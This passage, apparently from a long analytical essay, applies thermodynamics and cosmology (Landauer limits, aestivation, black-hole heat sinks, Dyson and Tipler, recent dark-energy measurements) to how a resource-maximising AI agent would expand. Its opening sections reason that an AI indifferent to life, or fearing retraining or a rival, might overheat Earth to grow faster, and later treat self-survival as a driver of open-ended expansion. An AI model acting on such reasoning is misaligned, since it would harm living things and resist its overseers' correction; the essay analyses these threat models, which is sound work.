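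On the same assumptions, the growth in energy use that Erdil and Besiroglu allow for would warm Earth by about 11 degrees if energy use rose a thousandfold and about 80 degrees if it rose ten-thousandfold. They are right that the limits on computing are remote, since chips could still become thousands of times more efficient. But if explosive growth relied on fusion or fission, the heat could become a problem for living things within decades of the growth starting.

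### Heat as a reason to leave

An AI pursuing computation does not need a climate that suits living things. Its machines could run at 60 °C, where erasing a bit takes only 11 per cent more energy than at 27 °C. A planet that hot could shed about 4,700 times as much waste heat as people produce today, compared with 80 times if warming were limited to one degree. An AI that disregarded life could therefore use more than 50 times as much power on Earth as one that kept to that limit.

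An AI could gain vastly more energy by leaving Earth. The Sun gives off 3 billion times as much energy as Earth absorbs, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for collecting it takes only a few decades. Computers are hard to cool in space because a vacuum carries no heat away. Zhu and Zhu expect orbiting data centres to need radiators covering several square kilometres. At 300 K, a flat panel radiating from both sides needs an area of about 1.1 square kilometres for every gigawatt of heat. But space has plenty of room for such panels, and their heat would not warm Earth.

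An AI would therefore be most tempted to overheat Earth before it could build much in space. A patient AI that placed even a little value on life could accept slower growth for those few decades, but one that feared retraining or a rival might not. An AI that was indifferent to life would not have to weigh growth against preserving it, and could use the overheated planet to expand into space.

### The only way up

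We can compare what technique and territory have to offer by counting how many times each could double an agent's computing:

| Improvement | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From today's transistors to Landauer's limit at 300 K | 35,000 times | 15 |
| From erasing at every step to reversible steps with one error in a trillion | 24 billion times | 35 |
| From starlight to an ideal spinning black hole | over 420 times | 9 |
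| From the sunlight Earth absorbs to the Sun's whole output | 3 billion times | 32 |
| From one star to a galaxy of 100 billion | 100 billion times | 37 |
| From one galaxy to the affectable universe | 20 billion times | 34 |

The first three rows list technical improvements, and the last three list ways to gain territory. An agent could make some of the technical improvements without expanding, and these might be enough if its goal is bounded. If it wants a fixed amount of computation, every gain in efficiency reduces the matter it needs, and an efficient enough computer would remove its reason to travel to another star.

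If an agent values computation linearly, doubling the computation it gets from each kilogram also doubles the value of every unclaimed galaxy, so greater efficiency strengthens its reason to expand. The prospect of greater efficiency can also justify delaying the launch of probes that couldn't receive the improvement later, because so few galaxies move out of reach each year.

Those gains eventually run out. Once an agent extracts 42 per cent of the energy in matter, later inventions can multiply that by at most 2.4. Error rates have no known minimum, but making errors rarer can't push a kilogram of ordinary matter much past Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Once an agent gets nearly all the computation it can from each kilogram, it needs more matter to compute more.

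## Does a cooling universe reward patience?

An agent that already computes as efficiently as physics allows can still get more computation from its energy by saving it for later. Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and space is getting colder. The same energy would erase far more bits in a trillion years than it would today, so it might seem that an agent that wants computation should wait a very long time before using its energy.

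### Sleeping through the hot season

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that very old alien civilizations might have spread out early, taken control of a large region, and gone to sleep until space is cold enough to compute efficiently. This is called the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the way some snails and lungfish sleep through a hot, dry season. It would explain why we see no sign of such civilizations.

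The gain from waiting is supposed to be a factor of about 10³⁰. Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space today at 2.7 K, and a computer can't stay colder than that without running a refrigerator. The expansion of the universe stretches this radiation, so its temperature halves each time the distances between galaxy groups double.

The cooling eventually stops, because the event horizon gives off faint radiation of its own, at a temperature of

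T = ħH / 2πk

where H is the rate at which space expands. In the standard cosmological model, H settles at one part in 17.3 billion per year, which makes T about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. (Sandberg and his co-authors use today's faster rate and get 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K.) Dividing 2.7 K by this gives 1.2 × 10³⁰.

Space must double about 100 times to cool that much, since 2¹⁰⁰ is roughly 10³⁰. At 12 billion years per doubling, that takes 1.2 trillion years. After that, there is no reason to wait longer. If the cooling never stopped, a patient agent could always do better by waiting another day and might never compute anything.

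An agent can benefit from a cooling universe without delaying its expansion, because it can expand first and wait to spend the energy. Waiting for the lowest temperature increases the number of bits each joule can erase by a factor of 10³⁰. The energy in Earth's mass would then erase about a hundred times as many bits as the mass of the whole observable universe would today. But if the agent also delayed launching its probes, the volume it could reach would shrink in the long run by about three parts in 17 billion a year, while each joule would become more useful by only one part in 17 billion. Sandberg and his co-authors therefore expect a short burst of expansion followed by a long dormancy.

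An agent would wait to spend its energy only if it discounted the future by less than about one part in 17 billion a year, or 0.000000006 per cent. Sandberg and his co-authors reply that an agent could switch itself off and discount only the time it experiences, so that a trillion years would pass in an instant for it. But the agent could still lose its store to a thief or an accident, and if the chance of that is more than about 1 in 17 billion each year, it loses more on average by waiting than it gains.

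### How much of the gain is realistic?

A computer warms itself as it works, and it can gain the full factor of 10³⁰ only if this warming is almost zero. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* considers a civilization 160 million light years in radius that radiates heat from its whole surface. Even one watt of power would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, about 10¹⁹ times the temperature of the horizon. Using energy more slowly lowers the temperature, but only in proportion to the fourth root of the power.

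The table shows what such a civilization could do with the ordinary matter of a supercluster, if it could turn all of it into energy:

| Working temperature | Power | Time until the energy runs out | Bits erased | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 6 × 10²¹ watts (a dim star) | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ watts (a large power station) | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million times |
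| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ watts | Over 10¹²⁹ years | 10¹¹⁵ | About 10³⁰ times |

(The published figure for the first row is 10⁸⁰ bits, but the energy and temperature given there work out at 10⁹⁰.)

The first row describes a civilization that wants to finish before its protons decay, if they ever do. In the last row, the heat from each erased bit takes about 10¹⁷ years to leak away. Sandberg and his co-authors regard the middle row as more realistic, because below about 10⁻⁸ K most memory errors come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent.

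A 270-million-fold gain from waiting is enormous, but an agent that values computation wherever it happens would gain more by expanding from one galaxy to the 20 billion in the affectable universe.

### Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's reply

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that aliens have no reason to sleep yet. Bennett, a physicist, showed that computers can calculate without erasing information, and Hanson, an economist, developed the model of grabby civilizations.

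Erasing a random bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. The entropy can go into empty space or into any system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. The difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have is its *negentropy*. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature of space.

To find out where the original argument goes wrong, they build a toy model of it with four parts:

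- a memory tape that gradually fills with random bits as a computer makes errors
- a machine that erases the tape
- a reservoir that supplies energy
- a bath, representing the radiation in space, whose temperature T falls over time

At first they suppose that the reservoir can supply energy but can't take in any entropy. Erasing N bits then means pushing an entropy of Nk ln 2 into the bath. Adding that much entropy to a bath at temperature T takes heat equal to T times the entropy, so the reservoir has to supply

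W = NkT ln 2

By Landauer's limit, halving the temperature T lets the same energy erase twice as many bits, so waiting allows more computation, exactly as Sandberg and his co-authors claim.

But hardly anything in the real universe resembles that reservoir. Suppose instead that we have two one-kilogram blocks of iron, one at 400 K and one at 200 K. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the eraser, which pushes the tape's entropy into the colder block, until both blocks reach 300 K. If each block takes 450 joules to warm by one degree, they can absorb about 5.5 × 10²⁴ bits, and the temperature of space makes no difference.

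Would the agent have done better to save the blocks until space was cold? Bennett and colleagues derive a formula that lets us check. A body with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, next to a bath at a lower temperature T, can be used to erase at most

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)) bits

If we apply this to the iron at the end of the wait, the blocks the agent has already used erase exactly 5.5 × 10²⁴ fewer bits than untouched blocks would. The total is the same whether the agent uses them early or waits. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that an agent can use the negentropy around it now "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

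By the same formula, the two used blocks could still erase about 10⁵⁸ bits at the temperature of the horizon in this idealized model, compared with the 5.5 × 10²⁴ bits that the agent could erase early. So the reply shows that an agent can be active today without sacrificing its future, but nearly all the computation would still happen in the future.

### When waiting does pay

Once everything within the agent's reach is at the same temperature, it can run an engine only on the temperature difference between its own warm matter and cold space. Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy strategy with a patient one. The greedy agent uses the difference immediately, which cools its reservoir to the temperature of space. As space cools further, the agent can use each small new difference, but halving the size of these steps doubles their number and quarters the gain from each, so the total gain halves.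 If the agent acts continuously, these later gains add up to zero.

For a reservoir at 300 K, the greedy agent can erase about 105 units of information, where a unit is C/(k ln 2) bits. An agent that waits until the universe cools to the horizon's temperature can erase about 1.4 × 10³² units.

Bennett and colleagues describe how the agent could keep working even at this stage. It could build an insulated container around a piece of empty space and trap the radiation inside. The trapped radiation is colder than the agent's reservoir, so it can absorb entropy. The agent can reverse this process later because it still controls the radiation, whereas it can't recover entropy that escapes into open space. It could build more containers for as long as it could find matter for the walls.

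They conclude that an agent benefits from waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used that matter until its temperature is even throughout. Its control must be good enough to stop heat from leaking between parts of the matter or into space. The universe is nowhere near that state today, with hot stars shining into cold space everywhere.

This gives an agent an extra reason to expand, because even cold, inert matter is useful as a wall. The reason also applies to goals other than computing. An agent that wanted to rearrange galaxies as art, for example, would lose energy to friction and face the same choice between acting now and waiting.

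The model assumes an infinite heat bath and perfect insulation, but a real agent can exchange heat with only a limited number of photons and would lose some insulation to imperfections. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether waiting would still be beneficial in a more realistic universe.

### Black holes as heat sinks

An agent that doesn't want to wait for space to cool can look for something that is already colder. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed black holes in a post to a mailing list, *the ultimate refrigerator* (1997). A black hole of mass M gives off radiation at a temperature of

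T = ħc³ / 8πGMk

where G is the gravitational constant. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, at which erasing a bit takes 44 million times less energy than at 2.7 K. A hole a billion times heavier is a billion times colder, and would stay colder than the radiation in space for more than 500 billion years. Dai suggested building an insulating shell around a hole, or simply pointing a computer's radiators at it.

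Hanson objected that moving the computer into the cold gains nothing. An agent could get the same result by erasing its bits somewhere warm and using a heat engine to exploit the temperature difference. Dai (1998) agreed in the same discussion. The benefit therefore depends on the coldest place the heat can reach, not on where the computer is.

However, a cold black hole takes in heat very slowly. By a rough calculation, a radiator has to be at about 0.4 K, only seven times colder than space, to push a single watt into a hole with the Sun's mass. With a hole of a billion solar masses, the radiator could run at about 10⁻⁵ K. An agent therefore needs a very large hole, a lot of patience, or both.

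Large holes also have far more room for entropy. The entropy that ordinary matter can hold grows roughly in proportion to its mass, but a black hole's grows with the square:

capacity ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁶ × M² bits, with M in kilograms

Two equal black holes that merge can hold nearly twice as much entropy as they could separately. Merging 100 billion black holes, each with the Sun's mass, would multiply their total capacity by up to 100 billion. If an agent's computing is limited by where it can put its entropy, it should gather matter instead of using it where it lies. The expansion of the universe makes that impossible for most galaxies, but the agent could still do it within its own cluster.

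This also changes how much an agent with a linear goal would risk. If black-hole capacity is the limit, half the mass is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. An agent that holds half would therefore gamble it for any chance above 25 per cent of having it all, where it would otherwise need a chance above 50 per cent. For an agent that holds a tenth of the mass, the threshold is 1 per cent.

The heat that goes into a black hole isn't necessarily lost either. Once space becomes colder than the hole, the hole gives off more energy than it absorbs. But a hole with the Sun's mass emits only about 10⁻²⁸ watts and takes roughly 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate, so a civilization would struggle to keep machinery working around it for that long.

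### A quiet agent can still want everything

Waiting could still be part of a sensible plan. An agent could settle as many galaxies as possible, use the temperature differences that would disappear anyway, and save most of its matter until the universe is colder. Cold gas is an excellent way to store energy because it keeps nearly all of its mass-energy for as long as its protons last, which is at least 10³⁴ years.

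Both sides of this dispute therefore expect a capable agent to gather resources early, but they disagree about when it should use them. Hanson thinks it should start soon but run its computers slowly, to waste less negentropy. He adds that it would have to stay active enough to watch for attackers.

That makes it hard to judge an agent's aims from how much energy it uses. Like Ord's hidden civilization, a sleeping agent may already control galaxies that look untouched. Sandberg and his co-authors expect such an agent to leave machines on guard, which might stop younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes.

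Sandberg and his co-authors argue that a sleeping civilization could ignore most natural losses, so we might see no sign of it. Starlight carries off very little of a star's mass, and preventing galaxies from colliding would use up more ordinary matter than it saved. They also consider wrapping a galaxy in a graphene balloon to catch escaping gas, but the balloon would have a mass of nearly 2 million Suns and save only about ten times that much.

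Commenters debating *That is not dead which can eternal lie* on the forum LessWrong found this hard to believe. One expected sleepers to round up stray stars and collect dust. Another pointed out that the losses, though proportionally tiny, are still an astronomical amount of energy. The same commenter asked why a sleeper that considers these losses too small to prevent would mind an impatient rival using a few stars early.

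The two losses aren't quite alike, because a rival, unlike a burning star, might keep growing. But the commenter is right that a linear agent has reason to prevent any loss when doing so takes less energy than it saves. An agent that leaves billions of stars burning probably either has little use for starlight or has a goal with a ceiling. Another commenter imagined the second kind of agent, which might give latecomers a trillionth of its territory as a kindness, or a billion stars out of 10²¹.

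### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to stretch a store of energy so that it lasts forever. Krauss and Starkman describe his plan in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* and argue that it fails.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of. He also assumed that an exact copy of a creature, adapted to half the temperature, would live at half the speed and notice no difference. The amount of thinking it does in a second is then proportional to its temperature T. Since each thought also takes energy in proportion to T, the power it needs is proportional to T². Over its whole life,

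total thought ∝ ∫ T dt

total energy ∝ ∫ T² dt

If the creature cools so that T falls as t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe, the first integral grows without limit when p is at most 1, and the second stays finite when p is more than 1/2. So for any p above 1/2 and up to 1, the creature thinks an infinite number of thoughts with a finite amount of energy.

With p = 3/4, for example, total thought grows without limit, in proportion to the fourth root of time. Half the energy is gone by the time the universe is four times as old as it was when the spending began, but the rest never runs out.

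Dyson saw a problem with this simple version. The creature has to get rid of its waste heat, and the most heat it can radiate at low temperatures is proportional to T³. When its temperature halves, it produces a quarter as much heat but can shed only an eighth as much, so at some point it can't cool any further.

His solution was for the creature to hibernate for longer and longer stretches while its radiators keep working. If the share of time it spends awake falls in proportion to T, total thought becomes proportional to ∫ T² dt and total energy to ∫ T³ dt. Total thought is then infinite and total energy finite when p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2. With p = 0.4, the universe must become 32 times older each time the creature doubles its total thought.

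### Why the plan fails if dark energy is constant

Krauss and Starkman wrote in 1999, soon after astronomers had found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If constant dark energy causes the acceleration, Dyson's plan fails because the creature cannot cool below the temperature of the horizon, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Once it reaches that temperature, every thought takes the same amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

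A refrigerator wouldn't help, because cooling anything below the horizon's temperature takes more energy than it saves. For the same reason, the creature can't power itself with the horizon's radiation, since it would need something colder to get work from that radiation.

The amount of thinking possible is finite but very large. Dyson estimated that a second of human awareness involves processing about 10²³ bits. Krauss and Starkman later calculated that a civilization could collect 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in one place. With that energy, a creature at the horizon's temperature could do as much thinking as a human would in about 10⁸⁷ centuries, if it could shed its heat.

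Krauss and Starkman also give reasons to expect an end in any expanding universe, including one without constant dark energy:

- **Alarm clocks break.** A hibernating creature needs something to wake it. A clock uses some energy while it runs, and any clock built from a finite number of particles will eventually fail. If it fails while the creature is asleep, nobody is awake to repair it.
- **Contact with space fades.** As the background radiation thins out, a creature would receive only a finite number of its photons in all of future time. Eventually it could no longer rely on that radiation to keep it at an even temperature. (In a universe with constant dark energy, the horizon's radiation prevents this.)
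- **New thoughts run out.** A system made of a finite amount of matter has a finite number of states. A computer that never erases anything could run forever on almost no energy, but it would eventually only repeat itself.
- **Energy is hard to collect.** Matter thins out as space expands. To gather an infinite amount, a mining machine would have to clear a volume each year that grows at least in proportion to time, for every tonne of machinery. Krauss and Starkman find no force that would allow this.

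The clock problem is less serious if the creature can keep making backups. Sandberg and his co-authors cite a proof that a system can have some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding copies, even if their number grows only with the logarithm of time. But the number still has to grow without limit, which is impossible with a finite supply of matter.

The limit on states is harder to get around, because it applies however efficient the computer is. Krauss and Starkman think shuffling the same data forever shouldn't count as life, but an agent whose goal was to keep repeating one particular pleasant hour might disagree. It wouldn't need new states, and a computer that made no errors could repeat the hour without using energy. Real computers make errors, though, and correcting them takes energy that will eventually run out.

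Krauss and Starkman mention only one escape: exotic gravity, which might, for example, allow information to pass into a newly created universe. They call this far more speculative than the rest of their argument.

### What a certain end does to a goal

If heat death is certain, an agent with a linear goal can achieve only a finite amount. It still has just as much reason to gather more energy, because at any given temperature, twice the energy erases twice as many bits. The agent has to hurry to reach galaxies before they move out of reach, which happens long before the energy runs out, but heat death itself is too far away to add urgency.

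An agent with a bounded goal can wait for the universe to cool instead of expanding to gather more resources. Suppose it wants to erase 10⁶⁰ bits and gains nothing from erasing more. At 300 K, it would have to turn about half the mass of the Moon into energy. At 10⁻⁸ K, it would need only a billion tonnes, the mass of a small mountain. Sandberg and his co-authors note that civilizations of this kind might be common, staying at home and waiting. But they think staying at home is risky, so such an agent might still expand for protection.

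Survival can be one of the most demanding goals, even though it looks modest, because it can take so much energy. If each copy of an AI has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any century, and the surviving copies replace it afterwards, 25 copies would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10⁵⁰ years. This assumes that nothing can destroy them all together. But running a single one-kilowatt machine for that long would take all the energy in the mass of 18 trillion Suns, which is more than the Milky Way contains.

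The machine could survive on much less by slowing down or sleeping, as Dyson's creature does. But each extra star would still let it last longer, so if it values every extra year equally, it has the same open-ended reason to expand as an agent that wants paperclips. If it only wants to outlive the Sun, it needs very little.

An agent might also want to survive forever and count anything less as failure. If heat death is certain, the agent will fail whether it controls one planet or a thousand galaxies, so its goal gives it no reason to gather resources. But if it assigns even a tiny probability to the physics being wrong, it again has a reason to expand.

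## What if dark energy is fading?

The event horizon exists only if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as it does in the standard cosmological model. Since 2025, several teams of astronomers have found signs that the density of dark energy is changing. If it fades to nothing, the horizon disappears and an agent could eventually reach any galaxy. If it falls below zero, the universe could collapse.

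### The evidence for a change

Astronomers describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density stays constant as space expands. If w is higher, dark energy thins out, and if w is lower, it becomes denser. To let w vary, most studies use the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the scale factor, w₀ is the value today and wₐ describes how w changes. Constant dark energy means w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

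Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a particular distance apart, and astronomers can use that distance as a ruler. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) compares the ruler's apparent size at different times in cosmic history. It uses observations of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of some distant galaxies) from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. Constant dark energy fits these measurements well on their own, but less well when they are combined with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

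Dark energy that changes over time fits the combined data better than constant dark energy, by 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, and the team had estimated its errors correctly, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, or about one in 1.7 million, before they claim a discovery.

The team then added type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness reveals their distance. The preference ranged from 2.8σ to 4.2σ, depending on the supernova catalogue.

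### Has the acceleration already stopped?

Son, Lee and colleagues at Yonsei University in Seoul made a much stronger claim in *Strong Progenitor Age-bias in Supernova Cosmology. II* (2025). They argue that supernovae from younger stars look fainter, even after the usual corrections. Stars were younger in the distant past, so astronomers would overestimate the distances to early supernovae. The team's correction grows to about 0.16 magnitudes, or 16 per cent in brightness, for light from when the universe was half its present size. With that correction, the combined data disagree with constant dark energy by more than 9σ.

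The claim that expansion is no longer accelerating is less certain than the 9σ suggests. It depends on the deceleration parameter, which is positive if expansion is slowing down. With one supernova catalogue, Son and colleagues get 0.065 ± 0.060, which is hardly different from zero. With another, they get 0.178 ± 0.061. They also had age measurements only for relatively nearby host galaxies, and inferred the other ages from the average history of star formation. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects the claim as a false alarm.

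### What the 2026 results add

New supernova data still point towards a change in dark energy. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported on a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovas.

A new DESI measurement weakened part of the evidence for changing dark energy. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) uses hydrogen gas that absorbs light from distant quasars. On average, the patterns in this gas should be as deep as they are wide. If astronomers assume the wrong expansion history when they calculate distances, the patterns look squashed or stretched. This measurement slightly reduced the conflict between DESI and the CMB, and the preference for changing dark energy fell from 3.1σ to 2.7σ. The team also changed how it treated the CMB, so the gas may not explain the whole fall.

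The Dark Energy Survey (DES), which used a telescope in Chile, provides a partly separate check. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combines DES data on supernovae and galaxy separations with gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) adds 11 quasars that each appear as several images because a galaxy bends their light, and astronomers use the delays between the images to measure distances.

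| Source | Data | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|---|
| Abdul Karim and colleagues | DESI and CMB | 3.1σ |
| Abdul Karim and colleagues | The same, with supernovae | 2.8–4.2σ |
| *DESI DR2 Results IV* | DESI and CMB | 2.7σ |
| *DESI DR2 Results IV* | The same, with supernovae | 3.2σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | DES alone | 2.2σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | DES and DESI | 2.3σ |
| Abbott and colleagues | DES, DESI and CMB | 3.0σ |
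| Abbott and colleagues | The same, without supernovae | 2.6σ |
| Wong | Lensed quasars, DESI and DES supernovae | 2.3–2.5σ |

The rows share much of their data, so they aren't nine independent confirmations. But the 2.6σ result is useful because no error in the supernova data could have produced it.

Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final results don't quite fit the standard model of cosmology. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) finds a 2.8σ difference between the survey's combined measurements and the cosmic microwave background. Part of the disagreement, over how strongly matter has clumped together, may have nothing to do with changing dark energy, because Abbott and colleagues find that letting dark energy change does nothing to remove it.

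Experts remain divided over the DESI result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by it, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted it. The evidence doesn't rule out constant dark energy, but it is strong enough to take other futures seriously.

### A test for horizons

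The horizon depends on how the universe expands in the future, which these measurements of the past don't cover. We can check whether a possible future has a horizon by evaluating the integral for the affectable radius, ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the end of time. If the integral converges, there is a horizon, and if it diverges, light sent today eventually reaches every galaxy.

When one form of energy with a constant w above −1 dominates the universe, a grows as tᵖ, where p = 2/(3(1 + w)). The integral then converges only if p is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3. Ord gives the same threshold. Ordinary matter has w = 0 and p = 2/3, so a universe containing only matter has no horizon.

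If w differs slightly from −1, the horizon moves but still exists. Ord says measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. If we repeat his calculation with a constant w of −0.9, the horizon moves from 16.5 to 19.4 billion light years and encloses about 60 per cent more galaxies. With w at −1.1, the horizon moves in to 14.3 billion light years and encloses about 35 per cent fewer.

### If dark energy fades to nothing

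If the best fit from Abbott and colleagues to all their data (w₀ = −0.82, wₐ = −0.63) also held in the future, acceleration would end in about 9 billion years. Matter would eventually dominate again, the scale factor a would grow as t^(2/3), and there would be no horizon. This is only an illustration, because cosmologists chose the formula that uses w₀ and wₐ for its simplicity, not because a theory predicts it.

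In this future, light leaving today would pass the old limit of 16.5 billion light years after about 32 billion years. By the time the smallest stars burn out, in about ten trillion years, it would have travelled about 340 billion light years. A sphere of that radius would hold roughly 9,000 times as many galaxies as the affectable universe does now. In the long run, the distance grows with the cube root of time, so the number of reachable galaxies grows in proportion to time.

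A probe that only coasts could still travel only a limited distance. Expansion slows it down, so the distance it covers on today's map eventually grows in proportion to ∫ dt/a², which converges even when ∫ dt/a doesn't. A probe launched at 80 per cent of light speed would never travel more than about 43 billion light years on that map. To reach every galaxy, an agent would have to keep refuelling its probes or building new ones along the way.

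Waiting would put no galaxy permanently out of reach, but an agent that wanted only galaxies it could reach before the smallest stars burned out would still lose about one part in 110 billion of them for each year it waited, a twentieth of the loss in the standard model. The halfway line would also disappear, so every colony could eventually report home and receive a reply, though a rebellious colony could also eventually return.

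Ord doubts that this would give an agent unlimited resources. Most matter may decay before the agent arrives, leaving particles so thinly spread that collecting them takes more energy than they provide. In a large enough universe, other civilizations would claim territory on every side, so each might end up with a finite share. But a civilization could still control an ever larger region of empty space, and Ord thinks Dyson's plan for thinking forever on a finite store of energy might then work.

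The horizon would disappear for good only if dark energy faded all the way to zero. Any constant remainder would eventually dominate the thinning matter and make expansion accelerate again, and the horizon would return, though farther out. Measurements could not rule out a remainder too small to detect.

### If the universe collapses

Schilling describes collapse as a remote possibility if dark energy keeps weakening. But weakening alone isn't enough to cause collapse in a universe without overall curvature. The square of the expansion rate is proportional to the total energy density, so expansion can stop only when that total reaches zero. Some form of energy would have to become negative to cancel the remaining matter.

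In some models, the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Luu, Qiu and Tye combine a slowly changing field with a negative cosmological constant and fit the model to DES and DESI data. In their best fit, expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends about 9 billion years after that. In *Rapidly descending dark energy and the end of cosmic expansion* (2022), Andrei, Ijjas and Steinhardt found that the measurements available then allowed contraction to begin within 100 million years. These dates depend on the model, and models in which the universe never collapses can fit the same data.

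A collapsing universe has a horizon because light has only a limited time to travel before the universe ends. If that happens in 20 billion years, light leaving now could cover roughly 16 to 23 billion light years, depending on how the collapse proceeds. That is close to the distance in the standard model, but a probe that reached the edge would arrive just as the universe ended. In the first 10 billion years, light would cover only about 8 billion light years. An agent could use only the galaxies within that distance for more than half of the 20 billion years, and there are about a ninth as many of those as in the affectable universe.

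Collapse would bring galaxies closer together, which would carry matter part of the way to an agent that needs it at home. But the sky would never get much colder than 2 K before heating up again, so an agent that had saved its energy for a colder future would have made a serious mistake. In a collapse dominated by matter, the sky would reach room temperature about 15 million years before the end.

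### Tipler's endless computation

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that a collapsing universe could allow infinite computation in a finite time. A mind could achieve this by doing the same amount of thinking each time the remaining time halved. To power it, Tipler's plan depends on the universe collapsing faster in some directions than in others. Radiation from the faster-collapsing directions would be hotter, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. Erasing a bit takes more energy as temperatures rise, but Tipler calculated that the energy supply would grow faster still.

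The parts of this mind also need to stay in contact. If the universe collapses evenly in all directions, ∫ dt/a converges at the end, so signals cross a smaller and smaller share of space and the parts lose touch. Tipler proposes that life would prevent this by spreading throughout the universe and steering the collapse so that the direction of fastest collapse switches again and again. An agent that believed him would have an exceptionally strong reason to expand, since it could think forever only if it controlled the whole universe in time to steer the collapse.

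There are several serious objections:

- Tipler assumed a finite, closed universe that life could fill. In an infinite universe, the agent could never influence anything beyond its horizon, so it couldn't steer the whole collapse.
- Atoms and then nuclei would break apart in the heat, and nobody knows how to build a computer from what would be left. Dyson thought that creatures in a collapsing universe could postpone their deaths by only a few million years, however deep they dug.
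- Known physics stops working about 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the end. Starting 20 billion years before it, the remaining time halves only about 200 times before then. Tipler needs it to halve infinitely many times.

The last objection doesn't prove that computation must stop, but nearly all of the infinite total would come from a period that current physics doesn't describe.

### If expansion tears everything apart

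If w stays below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands. Ord explains that the expansion would then pull apart clusters, galaxies, planets and finally atoms, before the scale factor became infinite in a finite time. Physicists call this the *Big Rip*.

For a constant w, the time left is roughly

11.5 billion years / |1 + w|

At w = −1.1, that gives 115 billion years. A formula in *Phantom Energy and Cosmic Doomsday* (Caldwell, Kamionkowski and Weinberg, 2003) implies that the Milky Way would be torn apart about 250 million years before the end, and that Earth would leave its orbit about a year before the end. Each year of delay would lose about one part in 4.8 billion of the reachable galaxies, slightly more than in the standard model.

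Even a tiny departure of w from −1 could disrupt a patient agent's plans. At w = −1.01, the universe would end in about 1.2 trillion years, around when a civilization sleeping through the warm era would expect to start computing. The civilization could use its energy earlier, but computing at very low temperatures would take far longer than the time available.

Current evidence points away from this future. The best fits put w below −1 in the past but above it today, and rising.

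### What stays the same and what reverses

| Future | Horizon | What an agent can reach | Yearly loss from delay | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dark energy | Yes | About 20 billion galaxies | 1 part in 5 billion | Until energy runs out |
| Fades to nothing | No | More galaxies in proportion to time | No galaxies lost for good | No fixed end |
| Collapse in 20 billion years | Yes | A similar number, but many too late to use | About 1 part in 5 billion | 20 billion years |
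| Big Rip at w = −1.1 | Yes | About 13 billion galaxies | 1 part in 4.8 billion | 115 billion years |

In all four futures, an agent with a linear goal and little discounting has reason to send probes to billions of galaxies. It also has time to prepare, since a thousand-year delay would lose it less than one part in a million of what it could reach. An agent with a bounded goal, already close to its maximum, gains almost nothing from a more distant horizon.

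With constant or vanishing dark energy, an agent can do far more computation by waiting for space to cool. If the universe is going to collapse, the agent should use its energy while space is still cold instead of saving it. If a Big Rip is coming, the agent can benefit from some cooling but has to finish computing before the rip.

If dark energy stays constant or grows, most distant colonies eventually lose contact with home forever, but if it vanishes, none do. If the universe collapses, colonies draw closer together, and an agent again has to worry about rivals that expansion would have carried out of reach.

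A fixed end to the universe also gives an agent that only wants to survive as long as possible less reason to expand. With constant dark energy, each extra star could keep it running for longer. But if the universe ends in 20 billion years, a one-kilowatt machine needs only the energy contained in seven tonnes of matter to run until then. The agent might still want more for repairs and defence, but extra resources couldn't keep it running past that end.

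## How should an agent act if resources might be unlimited?

An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure its resources are finite still has to decide how to weigh the 0.1 per cent chance that they are infinite. If its goal is linear in resources, that chance can matter more than everything it expects to find in the affectable universe.

### When a small chance dominates

Let everything the agent could gather under known physics be worth 1, and suppose there is a probability p that some undiscovered physics would give it N times as much. The expected value for a linear goal is

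(1 − p) × 1 + p × N

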